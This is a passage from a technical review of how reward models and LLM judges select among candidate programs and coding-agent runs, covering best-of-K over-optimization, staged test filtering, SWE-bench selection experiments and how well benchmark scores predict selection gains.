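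The remaining difference may be due to chance. The percentages for Gemini's programs are consistent with 325 cases, so RM-R1's lead over Qwen3-32B would be 15 cases and Qwen3-14B's lead over AceReason would be 24. Several cases can come from the same problem, so these differences are less certain than if each case came from a different problem.

The exercise also doesn't measure how many more problems a system would solve. Suppose two of five programs are correct, and the judge prefers one of them to all three incorrect programs but ranks the other below an incorrect one. The judge gets credit for only the first, although a system that kept the overall winner would have solved the problem.

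A comparison with random picking shows how different the two measures are. According to the preprint, four of the five programs were correct on 158 of Gemini's 256 problems. Picking one at random would therefore succeed on more than 60% of the problems, while the best judge scored 44.3% in the exercise. This doesn't show that the judges did worse than random selection, because a random judge's score in the exercise would also be much lower than its success rate at picking. Testing whether the judges helped would require having them pick one program per problem and comparing the results with greedy and random picks, as JETTS does.

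### When more candidates made the result worse

JETTS and CodeJudgeBench both fix the number of candidates, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) varies it. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, was an early demonstration on code that a larger pool of candidates can make a judge's final choice worse.

The researchers had four generators, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, write 32 responses to each problem. The code problems came from MBPP+ (also called MBPP Plus). The programs were almost identical at first, so the researchers asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which produced more variety. They then drew random groups of K responses, selected the one a reward model scored highest in each group, and plotted the success rate for every K from 1 to 32.

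With a perfect judge, this curve never falls. On MBPP Plus, many of the reward models over-optimized, meaning that beyond some point, drawing more candidates lowered the success rate of the one they picked. Frick and colleagues therefore report both the highest success rate on the curve and the rate at K = 32. A developer who saw only the highest rate would not know that drawing more candidates could undo the gain.

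Their pairwise results suggest two different causes. Some reward models ranked programs worse than chance. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44% of pairs, compared with 73% for correct answers on MATH. Such a judge lowers success from the second candidate on. If a generator is correct half the time and the judge picks the correct program in 44% of pairs with one correct and one wrong program, success falls from 50% with one attempt to 47% with two. Other models were better than chance overall, so their selections can only have worsened at larger numbers of candidates, because they scored some wrong programs very highly.

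Length may explain some of these failures. The benchmark includes a simple baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer response. It was right on only 31% of the MBPP Plus pairs, so the incorrect program must usually have been the longer one, and always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the reward models and prompted judges did better, with 74%. Many reward models are trained on human votes, and if people prefer detailed answers, such a model could learn to score longer responses higher, which would lead to errors on these programs. The request for explanatory comments may have strengthened the link between length and incorrectness, so it might not hold for ordinary code.

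The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller than the curves suggest, because Frick and colleagues dropped problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct. A judge has little influence on such problems, so dropping them makes sense for comparing judges, but a deployed system will encounter many of them.

They also tested which scores predict a reward model's value in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models' answers. Accuracy in predicting human preferences was the best predictor of these results. Scores on the best-of-K curves were less useful, and among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark's scores and people's ratings of the trained models. With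 only nine reward models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the correlation is for results after training rather than for selection.

### Running programs before choosing

All the judges above read programs without running them. Running even a few quick tests can filter out many of the wrong programs that such judges would overrate.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how much faster a small judge is than a full test suite on competitive programming problems, and they also combined the two methods. In this form of staged verification, quick tests first filter out programs that fail, which leaves fewer for a reward model to rank. Contest problems usually come with a few sample inputs and outputs, which can serve as the first filter.

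The formula for a judge with two error rates shows why two weak checks can work well together. This example combines judge A from the earlier calculations with a few quick tests that pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The generator is again correct 30% of the time and makes ten attempts. The figures below are calculated on the assumption that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

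| Selection by | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Success with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge A alone | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| quick tests alone | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| quick tests, then judge A | 80% | 5% | 84% |

Either check alone gives a success rate of 63%, but together they reach 84%, because an incorrect program has to pass both. The tests would also eliminate more than half of the ten programs on average, reducing the number of pairs to compare from 45 to about 10.

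The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. In the worst case, every incorrect program that judge A accepts also passes the quick tests. The tests then remove only programs that the judge would reject anyway, and success stays at 63%. This could easily happen with bugs that appear only on unusual inputs, since sample tests seldom cover those inputs and the judge may miss the bugs too.

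A judge that can run code could look for such inputs itself. Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct number in a list. One program sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, and another does the same after removing duplicates. They agree on most lists, but for 3, 5, 5 the first returns 5 and the second returns 3. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, even without a known answer. The judge then only has to work out the answer for one short list, which is much easier than checking both programs.

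The hard part is finding an input on which the programs behave differently. If a judge generated random lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000, the largest number would appear twice in only about one list in 400. A judge that first read the programs to look for where they might differ could find the list 3, 5, 5 immediately. Reading the programs therefore helps a judge choose what to test before running them to see what they do.

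Once the programs have run on the same inputs, the system can also group those that give the same outputs and choose from the largest group. This is a majority vote for programs. On the GSM8k and MATH mathematics tasks in JETTS, no judge reliably did better than taking the most common final answer. For programs, voting works only if correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If most attempts mishandle duplicates in the same way, the largest group will be wrong, and the judge has to recognize that a smaller group is right.

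## Experiments in which judges select among runs of coding agents

An agent working on a GitHub issue explores the project, edits files and ends its run with a patch, a set of changes to the code. A system can run the agent several times, each time on a fresh copy of the project, and submit one of the resulting patches. To choose the patch, a judge can read the runs, write tests and try them on the patches, or do both. Generating an extra candidate takes much more computation than it does for short programs, because a single run can use millions of tokens.

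The experiments below all use SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues, so one percentage point is five issues. A run succeeds if its patch passes the benchmark's tests, which sometimes accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

### Reading the run or testing the patch

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a judge that reads a whole run and answers YES or NO to whether it succeeded. The judge was trained on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs. The agent resolved 20.6% of issues with one run each. Using the judge to choose among 16 runs raised this to 32.0%, while a perfect judge would have reached 42.8%. With eight candidates, a judge trained only on runs by Claude and GPT models levelled off at about 22%, compared with 27% for one whose training data also included the agent's own runs.

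*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of selecting among 26 runs per issue. The agent resolved 34.4% of issues with one run. Selecting with a judge that read the runs raised this to 42.8%, and selecting with tests written by a second model raised it to 43.7%. Combining the two methods gave 51.0%, while choosing a correct run whenever one existed would have given 64.4%. The combined method keeps the runs that the judge scores highest, removes patches that break the project's existing tests, and ranks the rest by how many of the new tests they pass, using the judge's score to break ties.

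The combination works because the two methods fail in different ways. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct fix. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests accepted incorrect patches and rejected correct ones.

The reading judge could separate patches that passed the same tests, but it relied heavily on the agent's own account. In one failed run, it focused most on passages where the agent claimed its fix worked. Removing the agent's thoughts from the input lowered the success rate from 42.8% to 41.4%, and showing only the patch lowered it to 37.6%. The judges with these two reduced inputs had almost the same accuracy at classifying runs as correct or incorrect (68.8% and 68.0%), but their success rates in selection differed by 3.8 points.

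Running tests requires a working copy of the project's software environment. *SWE-Master* (2026) avoids this requirement by using SWE-World, a model trained on real test reports, to predict the result of testing a patch. SWE-World simulates the tests three times for each run, and its selections improved as the number of candidate runs increased.

### What SWE-RM learned from more and longer runs

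SWE-RM, the reward model that Shum and colleagues released in December 2025, also reads runs without executing code. They trained it on about 100,000 runs from roughly 170 projects, compared with 2,636 runs from 11 projects for the judge in SWE-Gym. With 32 candidates per issue, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% (52 more issues resolved) and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% (38 more).

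Judges trained on more than 20,000 runs generally selected better as the pool of candidate runs grew, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 selected worse. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar kind of run, which the judge may badly overrate. Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 runs improved selection only slightly.

The judge's maximum input length mattered even more. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the judge could score only 0.5% of the runs, and the success rate was 66.8%, about the same as for a single run. With 64,000 tokens, it could score 88.3% of the runs, and the success rate rose to 70.6%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score every run, and the success rate reached 74.4%. Long runs often come from difficult issues, so a judge with a short limit can miss the few correct solutions to those issues.

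Most other choices about training data made little difference to selection. Training on runs from SWE-rebench, a collection of automatically gathered coding tasks, gave 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max. Adding runs from two other collections changed neither figure. Mixing the generator's own runs with Claude's gave the best result for Flash and the worst for Max, but the differences were at most seven issues.

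The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data.

| Successful to failed runs | Flash: calibration error | Flash: issues resolved | Max: calibration error | Max: issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
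| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Calibration error varied more than fourfold, but success varied by at most 2.4 points. For Max, the ratio that gave the best selection had more than twice the calibration error of the 2:1 ratio the researchers adopted. This is expected in theory because selection uses only the order of the scores.

The researchers compared these training choices on the same 500 issues they used for the final results, so the reported gains may be somewhat larger than SWE-RM would achieve on new issues.

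### Similar AUC, different selections

Shum and colleagues also measured AUC, calibration and selection for earlier judges, including two from DeepSWE, a 2025 project on training coding agents. The table gives the results with Qwen3-Coder-Flash as the generator.

| Judge | AUC | Calibration error | Issues resolved with 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, reads the run | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
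| DeepSWE, reads the run | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| DeepSWE, runs generated tests | – | – | 54.6% |
| SWE-RM, reads the run | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym judge's AUC was only 0.007 below SWE-RM's, but the runs it selected resolved 54 fewer issues than SWE-RM's selections and did slightly worse than a single run. DeepSWE's reading judge had a lower AUC than the SWE-Gym judge but selected better runs. When Max generated the runs, the SWE-Gym judge's AUC was again close to SWE-RM's (0.752 compared with 0.768), but its selections scored 9.2 points lower.

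One reason is that the AUC pools runs from all 500 issues. Suppose an agent solves half of its issues 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A judge that gives every run of an easy issue the same high score and every run of a hard issue the same low score would have an AUC of 0.90. But it could not distinguish between two runs of the same issue, so its selections would be no better than random. The SWE-Gym judge also reads at most 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the runs in the researchers' test fit within that limit.

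### Equal selection and unequal training

Similar selection results can also hide differences between judges. Shum and colleagues trained two early judges that raised the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the first had about a third of the second's calibration error. When the researchers used each judge's scores to train an agent by reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with the first judge, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second.

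According to the SWE-RM paper, selection depends only on which run scores highest, while training uses the scores of all the runs. A judge that scores many failed runs too high can therefore still select well, as long as a successful run scores highest, but in training it would reward the agent for those failures. Training on SWE-RM's scores combined with test results produced an agent that resolved 54.8% of issues with one run per issue, compared with 51.8% for training on test results alone.

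The comparison of the two judges does not show whether AUC or calibration was responsible, because the judges differed in both. They may also have differed in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues identified as a cause of slow training. The paper's theoretical case for calibration rests on the claim that a perfectly calibrated judge would, on average, change the agent in the same way as the true labels would. But a judge that gave every run the same score, equal to the agent's average success rate, would be perfectly calibrated, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

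A later experiment suggests that training can succeed with a judge that often ranks runs wrongly. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B using a judge's scores for the first 40 steps of each run. The scores agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of pairs of runs, yet the trained agent resolved 51.6% of issues, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. The judge used criteria that a stronger model had written from past runs with known results, so other judges with similar accuracy may not train an agent as well. The paper also shows that training on each score's difference from its group's average cancels any error shared by the whole group, so poor calibration across issues need not harm this kind of training.

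### From four candidates to eight

The same September 2026 study tested how well SWE-RM selects among runs by two newer generators, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. It also reports the success rate of a random pick, so readers can calculate how much of the possible improvement over random selection SWE-RM achieved.

| Generator | Runs | Random pick | SWE-RM | Oracle | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
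| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 | 59.0% | 62.2% | 73.0% | 23% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8 | 58.6% | 61.6% | 76.2% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 64.8% | 66.2% | 76.4% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 8 | 64.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 22% |

Four more runs of Nemotron made another 16 issues solvable, but SWE-RM's selections resolved three fewer. With Qwen, 11 more issues became solvable and its selections resolved seven more. A change of three or seven issues could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that SWE-RM gets worse with more candidates. In every case, SWE-RM captured only between an eighth and a quarter of the headroom.

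The gains of 3.0 and 3.1 points with eight runs were also much smaller than those in SWE-RM's own paper. Yao and colleagues suggest that SWE-RM, trained mainly on Qwen3-Coder's runs, has trouble with unfamiliar agents. That is plausible, but the original experiments also used 32 candidates per issue instead of eight, and a different program to connect the model to its tools.

### Tied top scores

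A judge can't reliably select a correct run if it gives the same top score to correct and incorrect runs. Suppose five of eight runs tie for the highest score and three of those five are correct. The system has to pick one of the five at random, so it has a 60% chance of picking a correct run, however well the judge ranked the three lower-scoring runs.

Ties are common when a judge checks a list of requirements. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a model explores the project and writes criteria for a good patch, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A second model decides whether a patch meets each criterion, and the patch's score is the weighted share it meets. Patches that meet every criterion therefore tie at 1, even if one of them contains a bug that none of the criteria cover.

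Yao and colleagues counted how often at least two of the eight runs tied for the top score. The table shows this frequency alongside the share of headroom each judge captured, calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Nemotron: ties | Nemotron: headroom | Qwen: ties | Qwen: headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic rubrics | 57.2% | 24% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Adaptive rubrics | 56.8% | 27% | 31.4% | 35% |
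| SWE-RM | 17.8% | 17% | 18.0% | 22% |
| OpenHands critic, first 80 steps | 2.0% | 6% | 1.0% | 1% |
| OpenHands rubrics | 1.4% | −1% | 1.4% | −18% |

The researchers built the adaptive rubrics as a baseline. The model writes its criteria after seeing summaries of the candidate runs and their patches, so the criteria can cover differences between the candidates. With Qwen, this reduced ties from 88.8% to 31.4% and captured more than four times as much of the headroom as the agentic rubrics.

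A judge that rarely produces ties can still select badly. The OpenHands rubrics, a fixed list of criteria about how an agent behaves, almost never produced ties but did worse than random picking. The differences in their scores did not reflect whether the patches were correct. A tie does no harm when all the tied runs are correct, which probably happens often with generators that solve about 60% of issues on each attempt.

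### Judging runs before they finish

All eight runs have to finish before SWE-RM can choose among them, and finishing them used 25.7 million tokens per issue with Nemotron. Yao and colleagues mainly propose Contextual Early Reward (CER), in which the judge compares unfinished runs. The agent first takes 20 steps in each of eight runs. The judge writes criteria for comparing these partial runs and scores them all, and the agent continues from the best few. When the step budget runs out, the agent finishes only the highest-scoring run.

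The system retrieves lessons from past tasks to help write the criteria. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote these lessons by studying groups of runs that the judge had ranked badly. The researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of the group it came from. They excluded lessons drawn from the issue being solved, but 51% to 60% of the retrieved lessons came from the same project as the issue, so a project without such a history might benefit less.

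With a budget of 20 steps, CER resolved 64.8% of issues with Nemotron and used 4.0 million tokens per issue, compared with 3.2 million for a single run. A budget of 60 steps raised success to 67.6% with Nemotron and 71.4% with Qwen. The best judges of complete runs reached 63.4% with Nemotron and 69.4% with Qwen.

Yao and colleagues calculate that CER closed 51% and 49% of the gap between random picking and the oracle. These shares aren't comparable with the other judges' because those judges chose from eight independent runs, while CER produced its own candidates. CER continued only from promising openings, which may have improved the candidates as well as the choice among them.

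Some of the runs that CER judged had also already finished. After 60 steps, at least one of Qwen's candidate runs had finished on 483 of the 500 issues. The 453 issues on which none of Nemotron's runs had finished after 20 steps are a fairer test of early judgment. On those issues, the runs CER selected resolved 62.9%, compared with 59.4% for SWE-RM, which judged complete runs. On the 386 such issues for Qwen, the rates were 63.7% for CER, 63.0% for SWE-RM and 64.8% for the adaptive rubrics.

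In an ablation of CER on 100 issues, success fell by 3 to 4 points on average when the judge scored each continuation without seeing the alternatives. Removing an extra tie-breaking step lowered success by less than one point, so most of CER's advantage does not come from breaking ties.

The judge's scores are comparable only between runs of the same length. When the researchers scored one set of runs at different points, the average score rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although the runs' final results were fixed. A system that compared short runs with long ones would therefore tend to favour the long ones.

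### Stronger generators and unused headroom

In the available experiments, judges captured half or more of the headroom when the generator was weak and much less when it was strong. The next table lists the experiments by the generator's success rate with a single run or a random pick. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Experiment | Judge | Runs | One run | Judge's pick | Oracle | Share of headroom |
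|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | trained to read runs | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | agentic rubrics | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Jain and colleagues | reading and tests | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | agentic rubrics | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Yao and colleagues | adaptive rubrics | 8 | 58.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 27% |
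| Yao and colleagues | adaptive rubrics | 8 | 64.5% | 69.4% | 78.6% | 35% |
| Zou and colleagues | prompted generator | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |
| Zou and colleagues | prompted generator | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |

The experiments differ in their judges and numbers of runs, so the generator's strength may not be the main cause. Raghavendra and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the criteria and GPT-5 to apply them, both much stronger than the generators they judged. When each generator had to write its own criteria in the later study, the same method captured only 24% and 8%. A developer who can use Sonnet to explore the project could also ask it for a patch, which might resolve more issues than choosing among a weaker model's attempts.

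But a stronger judge can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in SWE-Gym captured half the headroom even though it came from the same base model as the agent. Another possible reason is that a strong generator's incorrect patches are harder to recognize. Errors in the benchmark's tests could also make up more of the remaining headroom.

The last two rows come from *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which tested MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in October 2026. Each model judged its own runs using Kwok and colleagues' prompting method. For MiniMax, choosing among three runs cost 3.5 times as much as a single run and resolved about two more issues, a gain well within the variation between repeated experiments.

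Zou and colleagues propose checking single actions instead. A small model (4 billion parameters) scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The agent had to propose alternatives on fewer than 4% of steps. The method raised MiniMax's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost of an ordinary run, excluding the cost of the small model. However, the researchers tuned the score threshold on 202 issues from the same benchmark. With DeepSeek, for which they did not tune the threshold separately, checking actions and choosing among three complete runs both resolved 74.3% of issues. Checking actions cost 1.13 times as much as a single run, compared with 4.19 times for choosing among complete runs.

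## Studies of whether benchmark scores predict selection gains

The experiments with coding agents each compared too few judges to show whether judges with higher benchmark scores generally select better. To test this, researchers score many judges on a benchmark, have each one choose from the same candidates on other tasks, and correlate the benchmark scores with the success rates of the chosen candidates. Because the candidates are the same, the success rate of random selection is also the same for every judge, so the judge with the highest success rate has the largest gain over random selection.

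Pearson's correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in selection results that benchmark scores account for. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the order of the judges. Without ties, Kendall's is the share of judge pairs that the benchmark orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so 0.6 means the benchmark orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

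### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper that claimed this kind of predictive value for its benchmark. It argues that earlier benchmarks predicted poorly because the better response in each pair usually came from a stronger model, so a judge could choose by style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in RM-Bench's chat, code and mathematics pairs. Each of the 228 code pairs contains one program that passed its unit tests and one that failed.

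RM-Bench has three versions of every response: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same text with one crucial word wrong. A longer version of the wrong explanation got 4.66. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, a leading reward model picked the correct one only 46.6% of the time.

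Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench score and the performance of models trained with that reward model through reinforcement learning. This result is for training, and results for selection can differ.

Malik and colleagues ran the largest study of selection, testing 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection. The models' average scores on the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. If the 113 models were independent, the true correlation would probably lie between 0.82 and 0.91. However, Malik and colleagues trained many of the models themselves from a few base models and two sets of preference data, so the result is less certain than it would be with independent models.

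The result also mostly concerns tasks other than coding. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the user's question, and questions with several right answers. Only one of the seven selection tasks, HumanEval+, involves code. Scores on the mathematics part predicted selection on HumanEval+ well, so a benchmark without code can help predict how well a judge chooses programs. But the 0.87 is an average over tasks, and a judge could raise it by being good at factual questions.

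All the candidates came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, which left the judges little to choose between. Even the selection results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. Benchmark scores will therefore probably predict less for a developer with a strong generator than they did here.

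### A narrower range of judges

A study that includes both very weak and very strong judges will usually find a high correlation between benchmark scores and selection gains, because almost any benchmark separates them. Developers normally choose among judges that are all reasonably good, which is harder.

Malik and colleagues give detailed results for 17 reward models, three of which they had deliberately weakened by reversing preferences in the training data. One of these three scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below random guessing. The correlation between benchmark and selection scores is 0.91 across all 17 models, but falls to 0.65 without the three weak ones.

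The correlation falls further, to 0.35, among eight good reward models from the same model family as the generator. Their benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but their selection scores range only from 51.2 to 53.8. The model with the highest benchmark score got 52.4 in selection, the average for the eight. Another model scored 8.5 points lower on the benchmark but got 53.6 in selection.

The smaller range of benchmark scores explains most of this drop. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation r in the full group becomes

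ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

in a narrower group, where u is the narrower group's spread of benchmark scores (standard deviation) divided by the full group's. For the eight models u is 0.26, so a correlation of 0.91 should fall to about 0.50 even if the benchmark works just as well for good judges as for bad ones. The remaining gap between 0.50 and 0.35 could easily be chance. With eight models, an observed 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.47 to 0.85. Adding just one more reward model, with 49.8 on the benchmark and 48.0 in selection, doubles the figure to 0.71.

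The same 17 reward models also have scores on other benchmarks, including both parts of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations. The table shows the correlation between each benchmark's scores and best-of-16 results, calculated from Malik and colleagues' figures.

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Eight good ones from the generator's family |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
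| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correct answers | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Across the full range of models, every benchmark appears to predict selection gains very well, and the choice between them hardly matters. Among the eight similar models, the correlations range from 0.11 to 0.78. Human votes have the highest correlation, but its plausible range is about 0.17 to 0.96, and the highest of five uncertain correlations is probably partly due to luck.

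Noise in the measured selection gains also weakens the observed correlation. If half the variance in those gains is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.64. Noise matters more when judges are similar, because the real differences between them are small.

An average benchmark score can also mislead because it includes skills that the selection tasks barely test. Two reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data scored 67.1 and 65.8 on RewardBench 2, but only 50.0 and 49.2 in selection, lower than all eight models above. Compared with the Tulu preference data, Skywork data tended to raise scores for safety and for keeping to the question, and to lower them for factuality. The selection tasks barely tested safety or keeping to the question, and factuality was the benchmark category that best predicted selection.

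How well a reward model selects responses doesn't predict how well it works in training either. Of the 17 reward models, three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the best selections. But when Malik and colleagues used them to train a Tulu model by reinforcement learning, its average score rose from 54.1 to only between 54.5 and 56.4. The eight reward models from Tulu's own family raised it to about 60.

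### Experiments with a known true score

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built an artificial setting in which they knew the true quality of every response. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the preferences for each. They then treated one model's scores as the true quality and used the other nine models as judges. Repeating this for each of the ten models gave 90 pairs of a true score and an imperfect judge.

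For each combination, they measured the judge's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench and used the judge for best-of-n selection. They then divided the rise in true quality from the judge's choices by the rise from choosing with the true score. If choosing with the true score would raise quality by 2 points and the judge's choices raise it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

Accuracy and this ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 for selection and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but judges with similar accuracy did produce quite different results. Prediction is probably also easier in this setting than in practice, because the ten models share a base and differ mainly in how many reversed preferences they were trained on, while real judges may make entirely different kinds of errors from one another.

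To explain the differences, Wen and colleagues start from a simple model in which a judge's score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution with variances σᵣ² and σ², then each extra point of judge's score is worth on average

σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

points of true quality. In this model, pairwise accuracy determines the ratio exactly. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to 0.65, and 90% corresponds to about 0.90. Selecting harder for a high score would bring smaller returns than the score suggests, but would never lower true quality on average.

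The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. When one reward model served as the ground truth, quality hardly fell as the number of candidates grew. With another, it fell noticeably for almost every judge, including some that were as accurate as judges tested with the first. Noise that is equal for all responses can't cause such a fall, so these judges must have overrated particular kinds of response. Accuracy averaged over pairs can fail to reflect this.

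Wen and colleagues also compared ways of measuring accuracy by their Spearman correlation with the selection results. The correlation was 0.635 with two responses per prompt and 0.656 with five. The best measure they tried on five responses reached 0.677. These differences are within their margins of error. Calibration error had a clearly weaker correlation of 0.173, as the theory predicts.

The type of task mattered more. Selection on code had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy on code and 0.46 with accuracy on mathematics. Selection on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and 0.24 with accuracy on code.

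### How Aletheia tests judges of code

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) applied this kind of study to programs. It used 4,903 competition problems whose tests had accepted more than 90% of known correct solutions and rejected more than 90% of known incorrect ones. Four weaker and four stronger open models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and the researchers ran each solution to find its pass rate, the share of tests it passes.

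Each item in the benchmark is a list of two to five programs from the same generator, exactly one of which passes every test. In an easy list, the others pass at most half the tests, and in a hard list they pass 70–90%. A hard list might include a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on an empty one.

The training set has 50,000 easy lists by the weaker generators. One test set resembles the training set. The other three each differ from it in one way, with either stronger generators, hard lists, or misleading additions to the programs. An addition might be a claim that an incorrect program is the competition's official solution, or that the correct one contains an error. No problem appears in both the training and test sets.

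The first measure is list accuracy, averaged over 16 verdicts per list. Random guessing gets 32.1%, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, because the four list lengths are equally common.

The second measure is Kendall's correlation, applied here to the programs in one list. The judge compares every pair of programs, and each program's number of wins gives its rank. The researchers compare this ranking with the pass rates:

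τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs with equal wins, and T₂ is the number with equal pass rates. T₂ is always zero here because the researchers chose programs with different pass rates.

The two measures can disagree about which judge is better. Suppose four programs pass 100%, 45%, 30% and 10% of the tests. A judge that ranks the first program correctly but reverses the other three has three pairs right and three wrong, so its τ is 0, although it picked the correct program. A judge that only swaps the first two has five pairs right and one wrong, so its τ is 0.67, but the program it ranks first is incorrect. In theory, list accuracy should therefore predict selection better.

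Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained 21 judges, using seven training methods at each of three sizes. The table gives the list accuracy of the full method, which uses reinforcement learning with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and of a similar method without long reasoning.

| Judge | Like the training set | Stronger generators | Hard lists | Misleading additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, short answers | 38.8% | 40.5% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
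| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B, short answers | 57.7% | 51.8% | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14B, short answers | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

Even the best of these judges picked the wrong program in a third of the hard lists. Long reasoning helped most at the largest size, raising average accuracy by 26 points, compared with 9 points at the smallest.

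### From Aletheia scores to selected programs

To test whether these scores predict how well judges select programs, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had all 21 judges pick one of 16 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random picks solved 15.6% of the problems and the oracle's picks solved 26.2%. The judges' picks solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the worst judge closed 9% of the gap between random and oracle selection, and the best closed 87%.

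The next table shows the Kendall correlation between the judges' ranking on each benchmark and their ranking in selection. The researchers calculated it separately for each judge size because larger judges rank higher on every benchmark, so mixing sizes would have inflated the correlations. Themis-CodeRewardBench, by Paul and colleagues, covers five qualities of code.

| Benchmark score | 1.5B judges | 7B judges | 14B judges | Clear differences predicted |
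|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, list accuracy | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 35 of 37 |
| Aletheia, τ | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 37 of 37 |
| RM-Bench, all tasks | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 34 of 37 |
| RM-Bench, code | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 33 of 37 |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench, all criteria | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 29 of 37 |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench, correctness | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 26 of 37 |

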